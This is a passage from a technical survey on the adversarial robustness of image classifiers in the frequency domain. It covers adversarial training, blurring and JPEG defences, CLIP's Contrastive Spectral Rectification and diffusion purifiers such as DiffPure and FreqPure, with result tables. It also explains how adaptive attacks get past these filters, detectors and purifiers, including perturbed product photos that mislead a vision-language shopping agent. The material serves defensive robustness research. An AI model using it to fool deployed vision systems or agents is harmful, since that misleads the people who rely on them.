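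It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from frequency. The module splits features with a soft mask, so its "high-frequency" part is the full feature map with some locations weighted more than others, and it can still carry coarse information. When Zhang, Weng and colleagues trained with either part alone, robust accuracy was almost the same (46.27% for the high part and 46.13% for the low). Replacing the mask with Fourier filters of two different widths changed the full module's result by less than a percentage point, so a sharp frequency division doesn't seem to be essential.

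Huang, Lin and colleagues propose a remedy with an even looser connection to spatial frequency. They penalise the difference between the Fourier transforms of the network's outputs for a clean image and for its attacked version. These outputs are class scores in an arbitrary order, so a "frequency" in that list doesn't correspond to fine or coarse detail in the image. A squared penalty would be equivalent to comparing the raw scores, but they use absolute differences, which worked better. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.19% to 50.02% and lowered clean accuracy from 81.98% to 80.04%. Averaging the network's weights over training for the clean branch recovered most of the lost clean accuracy. The method is useful, but its success isn't evidence that correcting a spatial-frequency bias improves robustness.

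### Robust, ordinary and diffusion features

Because diffusion models learn by removing noise, their internal features might be less sensitive to fine perturbations than a classifier's. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and one with a single linear layer on top of a frozen diffusion model. They ran PGD against each and averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the perturbations.

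The perturbations for the diffusion features had little high-frequency content and resembled those for the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet the three networks differed less. The ordinary network relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, although its perturbations still had the strongest middle frequencies of the three. The ImageNet diffusion model works on a compressed code of the image, so the encoder may also have shaped its perturbations.

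Despite the similar spectrum, the diffusion features were much less robust than adversarially trained models at larger perturbation budgets, though they withstood small perturbations better than ordinarily trained models did. Huang, Chen and Lin fixed the noise that the diffusion model normally adds, so that randomness could not make the features look more robust than they were. This matters because an earlier classifier built on frozen diffusion features had a reported robust accuracy of 46.0%, which fell to 17.3% when they averaged the attack's gradients over the randomness.

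They then used the diffusion features in adversarial training. An added loss term rewards the classifier when its features for an attacked image can predict the diffusion model's features for the original image. The diffusion model is not needed after training. All the networks in the table were also trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model. Training used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

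| Network | Clean accuracy, without → with guidance | Robust accuracy at the trained ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy at an untrained ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% | 70.25% → 71.77% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% | 72.00% → 73.68% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% | 43.54% → 47.64% |
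| ImageNet, vision transformer | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% | 50.75% → 55.81% |

The ℓ2 budgets are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2.0 for ImageNet. The gains at these budgets exceed those at the trained budget in every row, so the guidance did more than improve the networks' fit to the training attack.

As a control, Huang, Chen and Lin replaced the diffusion model that guides adversarial training with a classifier that had the same encoder architecture and was trained on equally noisy images. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% that adversarial training reached without any guide, and sensitivity to middle and high frequencies increased. Exposure to noisy images therefore does not explain why the diffusion features help.

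Frequency probably doesn't fully explain the gain. With adversarial training alone, the classifier needed only 14 independent directions in its feature space to keep 99% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the guidance added, it needed 42. It had learned more varied features, which measuring low- and high-frequency energy would not reveal.

### Budget or frequency

The training attack could have chosen any perturbation that stays in one frequency band and within the training budget. A model's accuracy against such a perturbation can't be lower than its accuracy against the best unrestricted attack of the same size. Consistent with this, every restriction made the attack weaker in Sharma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. So if a low-frequency attack within the budget defeats a model that had seemed robust, either the earlier test or the search was too weak. This happened with the 2019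 ImageNet network, where the low-frequency mask helped a short search find errors that a longer unrestricted search also found.

Most semantic attacks exceed the perturbation budget. ReColorAdv's colour changes can reach three times the usual cap, and an attack with the same allowance that was not limited to colour changes could do at least as much damage, since it could choose the same perturbation. The size of the change is therefore enough to explain why adversarially trained models fail against such attacks. Size may also explain why the filter-based attack of Kassis and colleagues defeats an adversarially trained model as well as purifiers.

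Adversarially trained networks can also fail when an attack is limited by a different norm from the one used in training. On a 224×224 image, a perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 at every pixel value has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. The ConvNeXt-B network in the table was trained against such perturbations, but without guidance it did worse against an ℓ2 attack of norm 2.0, a third as large. Whatever its frequencies, the ℓ2 attack can concentrate its energy in fewer pixels and exceed 4/255 there.

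Frequency has a separate effect when two perturbations are the same size and both far exceed the training budget. In Yin and colleagues' tests with noise of norm 8, adversarial training greatly reduced errors under high-frequency noise but more than doubled them under noise in the lowest 3×3 frequencies. The noise exceeded the budget equally in both bands, so the budget can't explain the difference. The Gaussian model can explain it by the shift of weight from high to low frequencies during training, which left less evidence to oppose a large low-frequency change.

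Fog combines the two causes, because it changes pixels by far more than the perturbation budget used in training and does so in the frequency band the trained network has come to depend on. The obvious response is to add such changes to the training set, but training against several kinds of attack at once creates its own conflicts.

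## Blurring, JPEG compression and other fixed filters

Fixed filters need less compute than adversarial training and can be placed in front of any model. But they remove some frequencies more than others, so an attacker who knows the filter can move the perturbation to frequencies the filter keeps.

### Gain at each frequency

A linear filter, such as a Gaussian blur, multiplies the amplitude of each wave in an image by a fixed factor called the gain. If X is the Fourier transform of the image, D that of the perturbation and H the gain, filtering the attacked image gives

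H[u, v] · (X[u, v] + D[u, v]) = H[u, v] · X[u, v] + H[u, v] · D[u, v].

The filter applies the same gain to the image and the perturbation at each frequency, so it doesn't change their relative strength at that frequency.

On a 32×32 image, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.84 pixels passes 95% of the amplitude at 2 cycles per image and 10% at 13 cycles. In the table, the image's amplitude is inversely proportional to frequency, and the perturbation's amplitude is 5 at both frequencies.

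| Cycles per image | Gain | Image amplitude | Perturbation amplitude | Perturbation ÷ image, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 65 → 61.8 | 5 → 4.75 | 7.7% |
| 13 | 10% | 10 → 1 | 5 → 0.5 | 50% |

Energy is amplitude squared, so the blur removes 99% of the perturbation's energy at 13 cycles but only 10% at 2 cycles. It also removes the picture's own fine detail.

Blurring can still help, because it changes how much each frequency affects the decision. A filter followed by a linear classifier with weights w is equivalent to a linear classifier with weights H · w. In the two-frequency Gaussian example, ordinary training gave weights of 1 and 10, and the blur's gains change these to 0.95 and 1. Accuracy without an attack falls from 92% to 86%. Under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.2 computed through the blur, accuracy rises from 50% to 79%, almost the 80% that adversarial training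 reached.

The example overstates the filter's benefit because it contains only one low-frequency feature. Real images have many weak features at the frequencies a blur passes, which is why Huang, Lin and colleagues' network trained on low frequencies had almost no robust accuracy. Retraining the classifier on blurred images would also undo the protection, because the best weights for the blurred data are about 1.05 and 100, and multiplying them by the filter's gains restores the original 1 and 10.

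A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood. It is only roughly low-pass, because it is not linear and so has no fixed gain at each frequency. It deletes an isolated bright pixel but keeps a sharp edge, although both contain high frequencies. On a flat row of pixels, a three-pixel median turns a perturbation of +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε into −ε, +ε, −ε, +ε, which leaves the highest-frequency pattern possible at full strength.

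### Rounding in JPEG

JPEG compression first converts an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, often halving the resolution of the colour channels. It then cuts each channel into 8×8 blocks and takes the DCT of each block. Next it divides each of the 64 coefficients by an entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number. To display the image, a program multiplies by the same entries and inverts the DCT. A coefficient c with table entry Q therefore comes back as

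Q · round(c / Q).

The JPEG standard's example table for brightness, which common software uses at quality 50, has an entry of 16 for a block's average brightness and 99 for its finest pattern. Lower quality settings use larger entries. Most of a photograph's fine coefficients are smaller than half their entry, so they round to zero.

A perturbation disappears from a coefficient if it is too small to push the coefficient to a different multiple of Q. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, write this condition as

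|d| < Q/2 − |r|,

where d is the perturbation's change to the coefficient and r is the gap between the original coefficient and the nearest multiple of Q. The table applies it to three perturbations that change every pixel in a block by 8 brightness steps, the usual CIFAR-10 budget. It assumes that r is zero.

| Perturbation | Coefficient | Change before rounding | Table entry | Change after rounding |
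|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightening | average brightness | 64 | 16 | 64 |
| Random signs | average brightness | about 8 | 16 | 0 or 16 |
| Random signs | finest pattern | about 8 | 99 | 0 |
| Checkerboard | finest pattern | 53 | 99 | 99 |

JPEG removes weak high-frequency changes but can amplify strong ones. All three perturbations have the same energy. The uniform brightening survives unchanged because all its energy is in one coefficient with a small quantization table entry. The random signs spread their energy over 64 coefficients, and JPEG removes most of the energy in the high-frequency coefficients. The checkerboard concentrates enough energy in its main coefficient to cross the rounding threshold, so JPEG nearly doubles that coefficient.

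Rounding explains only part of JPEG's effect as a defence. Lin and colleagues predicted how many coefficients would return to their clean values and compared this with a vision-language model's accuracy on attacked images. The rank correlation was 0.19 for photographs containing text and 0.26 for rendered shopping pages.

### Early results and adaptive attacks

JPEG compression looked promising as a defence at first. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked an ImageNet classifier with the fast gradient sign method and compressed the resulting images at quality 75. A perturbation of 1/255 lowered the average probability of the originally predicted class from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compression raised it to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression made almost no difference.

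The rounding rule fits this pattern. A random-looking perturbation of one brightness step changes each DCT coefficient by about 1, which is usually too little to alter its rounded value at quality 75. A perturbation of ten steps changes each coefficient by about 10, which is enough to alter the rounded values of many low-frequency coefficients. Dziugaite and colleagues also shuffled the pixel changes that JPEG had made and added them to the attacked images. This did not restore the correct answers, so the benefit came from the structure of the changes and not just their size.

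Later papers made stronger claims for JPEG compression. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reported that JPEG, especially in ensembles, could dramatically reduce the effect of attacks. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the newer JPEG2000 format worked better than JPEG against two gradient attacks, and attributed this mainly to the suppression of high frequencies. Blurring and median smoothing drew interest for similar reasons.

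These defences looked strong largely because the attacks took no account of them. Recent measurements show how much their performance changes under adaptive attacks like those of Athalye and colleagues. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put several filters in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and attacked ImageNet-type images with a budget of 4/255. The last three columns give the attack's success rate.

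| Filter | Accuracy on clean images | PGD on the bare classifier | PGD through the 5×5 average | PGD through a diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 51.4% | 87.6% |
| 5×5 average | 87.0% | 31.4% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Faint noise, then Gaussian blur | 89.0% | 32.8% | 100% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 89.4% | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |

Each filter stops most ordinary PGD perturbations. Some of the remaining errors come from the filtering, since the classifier also gets 11–13% of clean images wrong after they are filtered. The filters offer little protection when the attacker computes the perturbation through a suitable defence, even if it differs from the one in use. The attack in the last column used a small diffusion purifier and no information about the filters, and it succeeded on 82–96% of the filtered images.

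A 5×5 average removes waves that repeat every five pixels along a row or column, but passes 92% of the amplitude of waves that repeat every 22 pixels. The attack computed through this filter presumably relies on the frequencies the filter passes. The attack succeeded on every blurred image but on only about half of the unfiltered ones.

JPEG compression also works less well as a defence when the attacker has prepared for it. Lin and colleagues tested a shopping agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, that had to choose one of five products on a web page. The attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255. With JPEG at quality 60, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of pages when the attacker didn't know about the defence, and on 8.3% when the attacker accounted for the compression.

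In a second test, the model answered questions about text in photographs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. JPEG at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% against a set of attacks that included perturbations built to survive qualities 60 to 95. Adding a perturbation built for qualities 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 57.1%. Accuracy without a defence was 22.8%, so heavy compression still made these attacks harder.

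A smooth perturbation does not necessarily survive JPEG, however. Lin and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations hit their target on 41 of the 60 shopping pages, but on only 2 after the photo was halved in size, compressed with JPEG at quality 75 and enlarged. For perturbations built to survive such processing, the number fell from 37 to 31. Halving and mild compression barely affect smooth shading, so most of the low-frequency perturbation's energy should have remained. Its success may have depended on finer components, which clipping can introduce, or on exact pixel values. In either case, building the attack to survive the processing mattered more than making it low-frequency.

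Some smooth changes can get past filters even when the attacker hasn't planned for them. In *StyleAT*'s face-recognition tests, filter-based defences did worse than adversarial training against edits to a person's appearance, even though the attacker had computed the edits on an undefended model. Most of the energy in BoundStyle's edits is at low frequencies, which filters barely change.

### Why a filter's success does not identify the frequency

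Maiya and colleagues argue that a successful blur does not show that the perturbation was high-frequency, because the experiment has no control. Showing that high frequencies matter more than low ones would also require removing the low frequencies and checking whether the attack survives. But low frequencies carry much of the information about the class, so removing them causes errors even without an attack.

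Another reason for caution is that the blur in the example above removes 89% of white noise's energy on a 32×32 image, because most of the available frequencies are high. It would therefore weaken a perturbation spread evenly across all frequencies almost as much as one concentrated in the high frequencies.

Wang and colleagues found that blurring stopped about two thirds of ordinary PGD perturbations on ImageNet-type images. Yet Luo, Lin and colleagues measured the energy of PGD perturbations on ImageNet and found more of it at low frequencies than in white noise. Blurring can still work because about two thirds of the energy lies outside the lowest quarter of the coefficients. A perturbation that only just crosses the decision boundary may also stop working after losing a little of its energy at any frequency.

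### Contrastive Spectral Rectification

A defence can also use a low-pass-filtered image as a reference instead of as the final input. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR; Nie, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) does this for CLIP. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, and classifies an image by finding the class description with the closest embedding. CSR requires no retraining.

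Nie, Zhang and colleagues gradually removed the higher frequencies from 1,000 ImageNet images. The embeddings of clean images, and of images with random noise of up to 4/255, changed slowly. Those of attacked images changed abruptly, even at an attack budget of 1/255. CSR therefore computes

C(x) = cos( f(x), f(x_low) ),

where f is CLIP's image encoder, x_low is the image after a Gaussian low-pass filter with a Fourier radius of 40, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. If C is at least 0.85, CSR returns the image unchanged.

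Otherwise, it searches for a correction δ that maximises

cos( f(x + δ), f(x_low) ) − λ · cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ).

The first term pulls the corrected image towards the filtered one in embedding space, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes it away from the attacked one. The search takes three PGD steps, limits the correction to 4/255 per pixel value and keeps the best result. The corrected image retains its fine detail, so CSR avoids much of the accuracy loss from blurring. On the six general data sets, with attacks of 1/255, accuracy was 69.8% with both terms, 51.6% with only the first and 44.7% with only the second.

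Across 16 data sets, CSR kept 58.1% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, compared with 34.5% for low-pass filtering alone. The best competing defence that needs no retraining, R-TPT, adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image and kept 51.2%. CSR lowered average clean accuracy by only 0.7 points. The next table shows accuracy under a stronger attack, AutoAttack's adaptive-step version of PGD at 4/255. FARE is a version of CLIP with an adversarially trained image encoder.

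| Data sets | Clean accuracy, CLIP → CSR | Low-pass filter alone | R-TPT | FARE | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (6) | 79.4% → 78.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Fine-grained classes (4) | 76.2% → 74.8% | 8.2% | 42.8% | 55.2% | 60.3% |
| Scenes (2) | 40.3% → 39.8% | 6.9% | 26.4% | 24.2% | 34.2% |
| Specialised images (4) | 39.2% → 39.0% | 16.7% | 23.2% | 27.6% | 32.6% |

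CSR averages 48.4% over the four groups, about 18 points above R-TPT's 30.2%. Its lead over FARE is smaller, at about 5 points, but FARE lowers clean accuracy by 11 to 17 points.

Some of CSR's accuracy figures are suspiciously high. Under ordinary PGD at 4/255, it classified 43.8% of attacked scene photographs correctly, compared with 39.8% of clean ones. Nie, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack reveals where the decision boundary lies, because it pushes an image away from its correct class in a direction that CSR can reverse.

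Part of CSR's advantage depends on the attacker's objective. Targeted attacks, which push the image towards a chosen wrong class, should reveal less about the correct class, and CSR does worse against them. On ImageNet, CSR's accuracy was about 60% against attacks that weakened the match between the image and its correct description, but 45–47% against targeted attacks, about the same as FARE's.

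Nie, Zhang and colleagues report no adaptive attack computed through CSR itself. This is a serious omission, because similar defences have failed such tests. *ATAC* (2025) tested both its own correction method for CLIP and TTC, the earlier defence closest to CSR. Both lost most of their robustness under adaptive attacks at 4/255, although ATAC kept more than TTC. CSR's accuracy under an adaptive attack could be much lower than the table shows.

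CSR also relies on CLIP being hard to attack at low frequencies. When Nie, Zhang and colleagues confined attacks to one band, a low-frequency attack needed a perturbation of about 16/255, which was visible as smooth waves, to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255. They attribute the difference to CLIP's gradients, which have about 90% of their energy at middle and high frequencies for 224-pixel inputs and 95% for 336-pixel inputs.

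Those gradient shares are weak evidence of a high-frequency preference. If the low band ends at CSR's filter radius of 40, white noise would have 90% of its energy above that band at 224 pixels and 96% at 336. If a linear model's gradient were white noise at 224 pixels, its ℓ2 margin would be about three times larger in the low band than in the high band, because the low band has a ninth as many frequencies. The attack budgets differ eightfold, which suggests that CLIP resists low-frequency changes for some further reason. Other models may not share this resistance. Guo and colleagues' low-frequency attack on an ImageNet classifier needed only 1.6 times the ℓ2 size of an unrestricted one.

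Outside CSR's usual setting, its accuracy depended on whether the filter weakened the attack. Against an unrestricted 32×32-pixel patch in a corner of the image, CSR had 57.3% accuracy, compared with 30.0% for TTC. Blurring weakens the pattern inside the patch, so the filtered image remains a useful reference. Against the colour-curve attack, CSR reached only 3.7%, compared with 2.2% for undefended CLIP. The filter does not remove the colour change, so the reference is wrong too.

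The colour attack has no tight norm limit, so its success may be due to the size of the change as well as its frequency. A more direct test would be a low-frequency attack at 16/255, the budget that worked against undefended CLIP, but Nie, Zhang and colleagues did not run one against CSR.

### Detection by spectrum

CSR's first step is a detector that flags images whose embeddings change too much under filtering. Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2018, similarly compares a classifier's outputs before and after median smoothing or limiting each pixel to fewer possible values. Other detectors learn to separate clean images from attacked ones using their Fourier amplitudes or phases.

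Detection can work very well against familiar attacks. For PGD at 1/255, CSR scored a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one at least 95% of the time on each of 15 data sets. High frequencies are useful for detection because natural images have little energy there, so even a small perturbation stands out.

At low frequencies, the image's own variation can hide the perturbation. Lin and colleagues found this problem in SSNI, a purifier that estimates, without Fourier features, how strongly to clean each image. Low-frequency perturbations of up to 64/255 were visible to people but raised the estimate only about 1% above its value for the clean image.

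An attacker can also optimise against the detector. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods in 2017. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tests such an attack, which keeps the pattern's range of values below the detection threshold. Evading detection can weaken an attack, though. In the *ATAC* experiments, attacks that tried to avoid triggering the correction were less effective than those that didn't.

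## How diffusion purifiers act on each frequency

A diffusion purifier's gain at each frequency depends on how strong that frequency usually is in the model's training images and on how much noise the defender adds. A Gaussian blur, by contrast, applies the same set of gains to every image.

### The DiffPure procedure and its noise level

DiffPure mixes every incoming image, attacked or not, with white noise, and then a diffusion model rebuilds it. The defender chooses a stopping time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise). This sets ᾱ, the fraction of the image's power that remains in the noisy version. Under the usual linear schedule, ᾱ is about 0.90 at t* = 0.1 and 0.20 at t* = 0.4.

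The diffusion model returns to time zero in small steps, about 100 of them from t* = 0.1. At each step, it estimates the noise ẑ in the current image xₜ, which gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ẑ) / √ᾱₜ.

The sampler moves a little towards x̂₀, adds a small amount of fresh noise and repeats. The classifier receives the final, noise-free image.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as t* grew, from 91.03% at 0.075 to 89.02% at 0.1, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t* values were between 0.075 and 0.1 for norm-bounded attacks and 0.15 for the warping attack StAdv. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested higher noise levels on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 classifier and PGD attacks at 4/255.

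| Stopping time t* | ᾱ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

*NADD* (2026) argues that purifiers usually add too little noise to be robust.

Nie and colleagues' upper limit on the distance between the purified and clean images starts at the size of the perturbation and grows with t*, so it doesn't guarantee that purification brings an attacked image closer to the original. In practice, the distance increases. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) reports that the average ℓ2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. Their similarity to the originals, on a standard measure of structural similarity, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

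Purification reduced the statistical distance between the distributions of attacked and clean images, as the theory predicts. But Yuezhang and Wei found no consistent relation between this distance and robust accuracy across purifiers and noise levels.

### The gain for Gaussian images

A simplified model shows which parts of the input survive. Suppose that each frequency coefficient X of a clean image follows a bell curve with mean zero and power S, independently of the others. Scale the transform so that white noise has power 1 at every coefficient. If the attack adds D, the noisy coefficient is

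Y = √ᾱ · (X + D) + √(1 − ᾱ) · Z.

The diffusion model has learned from clean images, so it estimates X as if D were zero. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is a multiple of Y, and the multiplier is

E[XY] / E[Y²] = √ᾱ · S / (ᾱS + 1 − ᾱ).

Y contains the input X + D multiplied by another √ᾱ, so the gain on the input is

g = ᾱS / (ᾱS + 1 − ᾱ).

Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, give the same formula in a different notation.

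At ᾱ = 0.9, the gain is 0.999 for S = 100, 0.9 for S = 1 and 0.08 for S = 0.01. A perturbation therefore passes almost unchanged at frequencies where images are strong and nearly disappears where they are weak.

The image's own fine detail shrinks by the same factor, as it would in a blur, but the sampler then adds fresh noise. In the Gaussian model, this noise adds exactly enough variation to bring the output's power back to S at every frequency. At S = 0.01, less than 1% of the output's power comes from the original image, and the rest is new detail that is typical under the model.

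A rough model of a 32×32 image has power that falls as 10/f², where f is spatial frequency. This corresponds to a contrast (standard deviation) of about 57 brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

| Cycles per image | Image power S | Gain at t* = 0.1 (ᾱ = 0.90) | Gain at t* = 0.2 (ᾱ = 0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
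| 16 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

At t* = 0.1, about 21% of a white-noise perturbation's energy survives, compared with about 65% for a perturbation with the same spectrum as the image.

Larger pictures tolerate more noise. With the same contrast and 1/f² spectrum, the gain at t* = 0.1 falls to one half at about 9 cycles per image for a 32-pixel picture and at about 59 cycles for a 256-pixel one. Raising t* to 0.3 lowers the half-gain point to 16 cycles on the larger picture, which still preserves the coarse shape of most objects. This helps explain why the best noise levels are higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and why Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.4 or 0.5 for large face photographs.

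The gain also links purification to adversarial training, because both defences reduce the classifier's weights most, proportionally, at frequencies where images have little power. In the Gaussian example, ordinary training weights each frequency by μ/σ², and adversarial training changes this to μ/(σ² + κ). Putting the purifier in front of the ordinary classifier multiplies each weight by S/(S + κ), with κ = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ. If the class means are close together compared with the spread within each class, S is nearly σ², so the resulting weight is also nearly μ/(σ² + κ).

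The gain also depends on the sampler. For samplers that add no fresh noise during the reverse process, Wang and Vastola's solution implies a gain of √g instead of g. At t* = 0.1, such a sampler keeps about 42% of a white-noise perturbation's energy, twice as much as the random sampler. Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.86% with a sampler of this kind and 70.64% with the random one. They attribute the improvement to the randomness, which also makes gradients harder to estimate, but the difference in gain may have contributed.

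### Where learned denoisers depart from the Gaussian model

Wang and Vastola compared trained diffusion models with this Gaussian approximation. At moderate to high noise, the networks behaved almost linearly, and the approximation was good enough to replace the first 15–30% of the steps in image generation. At low noise, a mixture of several Gaussians described the networks better. DiffPure on CIFAR-10 uses only about the last tenth of the generation process, where noise is low and the single Gaussian is least reliable.

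In a mixture, each component has its own set of gains, and at low noise the component that best matches the image dominates, so the gain depends on what the image contains. Fine noise in a clear sky can vanish almost completely, while equally fine detail along a sharp edge survives because edges are common in photographs. A perturbation can also change which component dominates, so that the model generates different content. This can't happen under the Gaussian formula, because its gain never depends on the input.

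Yuezhang and Wei measured the compression directly by fixing the purifier's random numbers and giving it many slightly different versions of an image. The versions lay about 1.00 from their centre in ℓ2 distance before purification and 0.24 after, so about 6% of the variation's energy survived. The Gaussian estimate for white noise was 21%. The noise levels may differ, but one would expect a network that adapts to the image to compress more strongly. Models that compressed more also gained more robustness when the randomness was fixed.

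When the randomness was left on, by contrast, the purifier's own noise accounted for roughly 170 times as much variance as the differences between inputs. The purified versions of a single clean image lay about 3.28 from their centre.

Yuezhang and Wei's analysis also suggests that frequency only roughly predicts which perturbations survive purification. Purification shrinks changes that lead away from plausible images, such as most pixel noise, and largely preserves changes that lead from one plausible image to another, such as most smooth shading. But shifting an edge by one pixel is a high-frequency perturbation that still produces a natural picture, so a purifier should largely preserve it.

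*Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) found that different purifiers alter different frequency bands, and that the diffusion purifier GridPure is an exception to the common assumption that high frequencies are more vulnerable. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes perturbations that protect pictures from people who want to train image generators on them. These perturbations push the purifier's output away from natural images mainly at high frequencies, where purification has the weakest control. So an attacker may still influence the fine detail a purifier generates, even though the purifier discards much of the detail it receives.

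### FreqPure's measure of damage

If attacks do little harm to the lowest frequencies, a purifier could copy those from the input and rebuild only the rest. This is the idea behind Pei and colleagues' purifier, FreqPure. To support it, they attacked 512 ImageNet pictures with PGD and AutoAttack at several budgets, using five networks that included convolutional ones and a transformer. They then compared the Fourier transforms of the clean image, X, and the attacked image, Xₐ. For amplitude, they averaged

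| |Xₐ| − |X| | / |X|,

and for phase the absolute change in angle. Both kinds of damage rose with frequency, almost without interruption.

Dividing by |X| matters because it measures the perturbation relative to the image, so the measured damage rises with frequency even if the perturbation weakens. Pei and colleagues don't divide the phase measure by anything, but it has a similar normalisation built in, because a perturbation much weaker than the image at some frequency can turn the phase there by at most about |D|/|X| radians.

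The curves therefore show that perturbations fall off more slowly with frequency than photographs do. This is compatible with the finding that PGD perturbations on ImageNet have more low-frequency energy than white noise. Damage relative to the image is still a sensible measure for deciding what to copy from an attacked image.

Pei and colleagues also prove two results about the noise that a purifier adds. In the corrected version of the first, the variance of the change in amplitude is approximately

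(1 − ᾱ)/2 − (1 − ᾱ)² / (16 · |X|² · ᾱ),

and the variance of the change in phase is approximately

1 / √(1 − 1/SNR²) − 1,

where SNR = √ᾱ|X| / (√(1 − ᾱ)|Z|) is the signal-to-noise ratio. Both grow as the purifier adds noise. Pei and colleagues conclude that existing purifiers damage all frequencies indiscriminately and lose more of the image than necessary.

"Indiscriminately" is too strong. The formulas give the following standard deviations at ᾱ = 0.9 for noise of typical strength.

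| Image amplitude at the frequency | Change in amplitude | Change in phase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 (2%) | 1.4° |
| 1 | 0.22 (22%) | 14° |
| 0.1 | formula does not apply | formula does not apply |

The noise shifts the stronger amplitudes by nearly the same absolute amount, so a strong wave changes little relative to its own amplitude. The derivations assume that the image is stronger than the noise, which fails for an amplitude of 0.1. They also cover only the first half of purification, before the model has restored anything. There is still some damage to prevent on small images, where even the 2-cycle wave has a power of only about 2.5.

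### Copying low frequencies from the input

FreqPure adds noise as DiffPure does but changes the denoising process. At each denoising step, it takes the Fourier transform of the estimated clean image x̂₀. It replaces the estimated amplitudes with those of the attacked image at frequencies within a radius D_A of zero. At frequencies within a radius D_P of zero, it limits the estimated phases to within δ of the attacked image's phases. All other amplitudes and phases stay as the model estimated them. The sampler then continues from the edited estimate.

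The best settings on CIFAR-10 were D_A = 3, D_P = 2 and δ = 0.2. A radius of 3 covers 25 of the 1,024 frequencies in a 32×32 image, and a radius of 2 covers 9. Natural images concentrate their energy at low frequencies, so those 25 hold about 44% of the energy in a 1/f² spectrum, even excluding the average brightness.

Pei and colleagues revised their results after publication at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The updated CIFAR-10 figures, for attacks at 8/255 on a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, are:

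| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 56.84% | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.47% |
| FreqPure | 92.19% | 59.39% | 77.35% |
| An adversarially trained network | 88.54% | 65.93% | 63.38% |

PGD tests the purifiers more informatively because it reduced accuracy more for all three. It ran for 200 steps, averaged 20 gradients per step and used Lee and Kim's gradient method. Under PGD, FreqPure scored 2.6 percentage points higher than DiffPure but 6.5 points lower than adversarial training. On ImageNet, FreqPure kept 59.77% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with 48.24% for DiffPure at its best noise level. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that accurate gradients through purifiers are still difficult to compute, so better attacks could lower all these figures.

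Copying amplitudes alone raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.68% to 77.35% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.79% to 89.07%. Adding the phase limit left robust accuracy at 77.35% and raised clean accuracy to 92.19%.

The copying becomes a weakness if the perturbation is low-frequency, because FreqPure then puts the perturbed amplitudes back at every step. In the 32×32 example, DiffPure's gain at 1 cycle is 0.99 at t* = 0.1 but 0.71 at t* = 0.4, so a defender can weaken a smooth perturbation by adding a lot of noise. FreqPure, however, copies the lowest-frequency amplitudes from the attacked image at any noise level, so a uniform brightening or colour cast, which lies entirely at zero frequency, passes through almost unchanged. Nie and colleagues say that even plain DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions.

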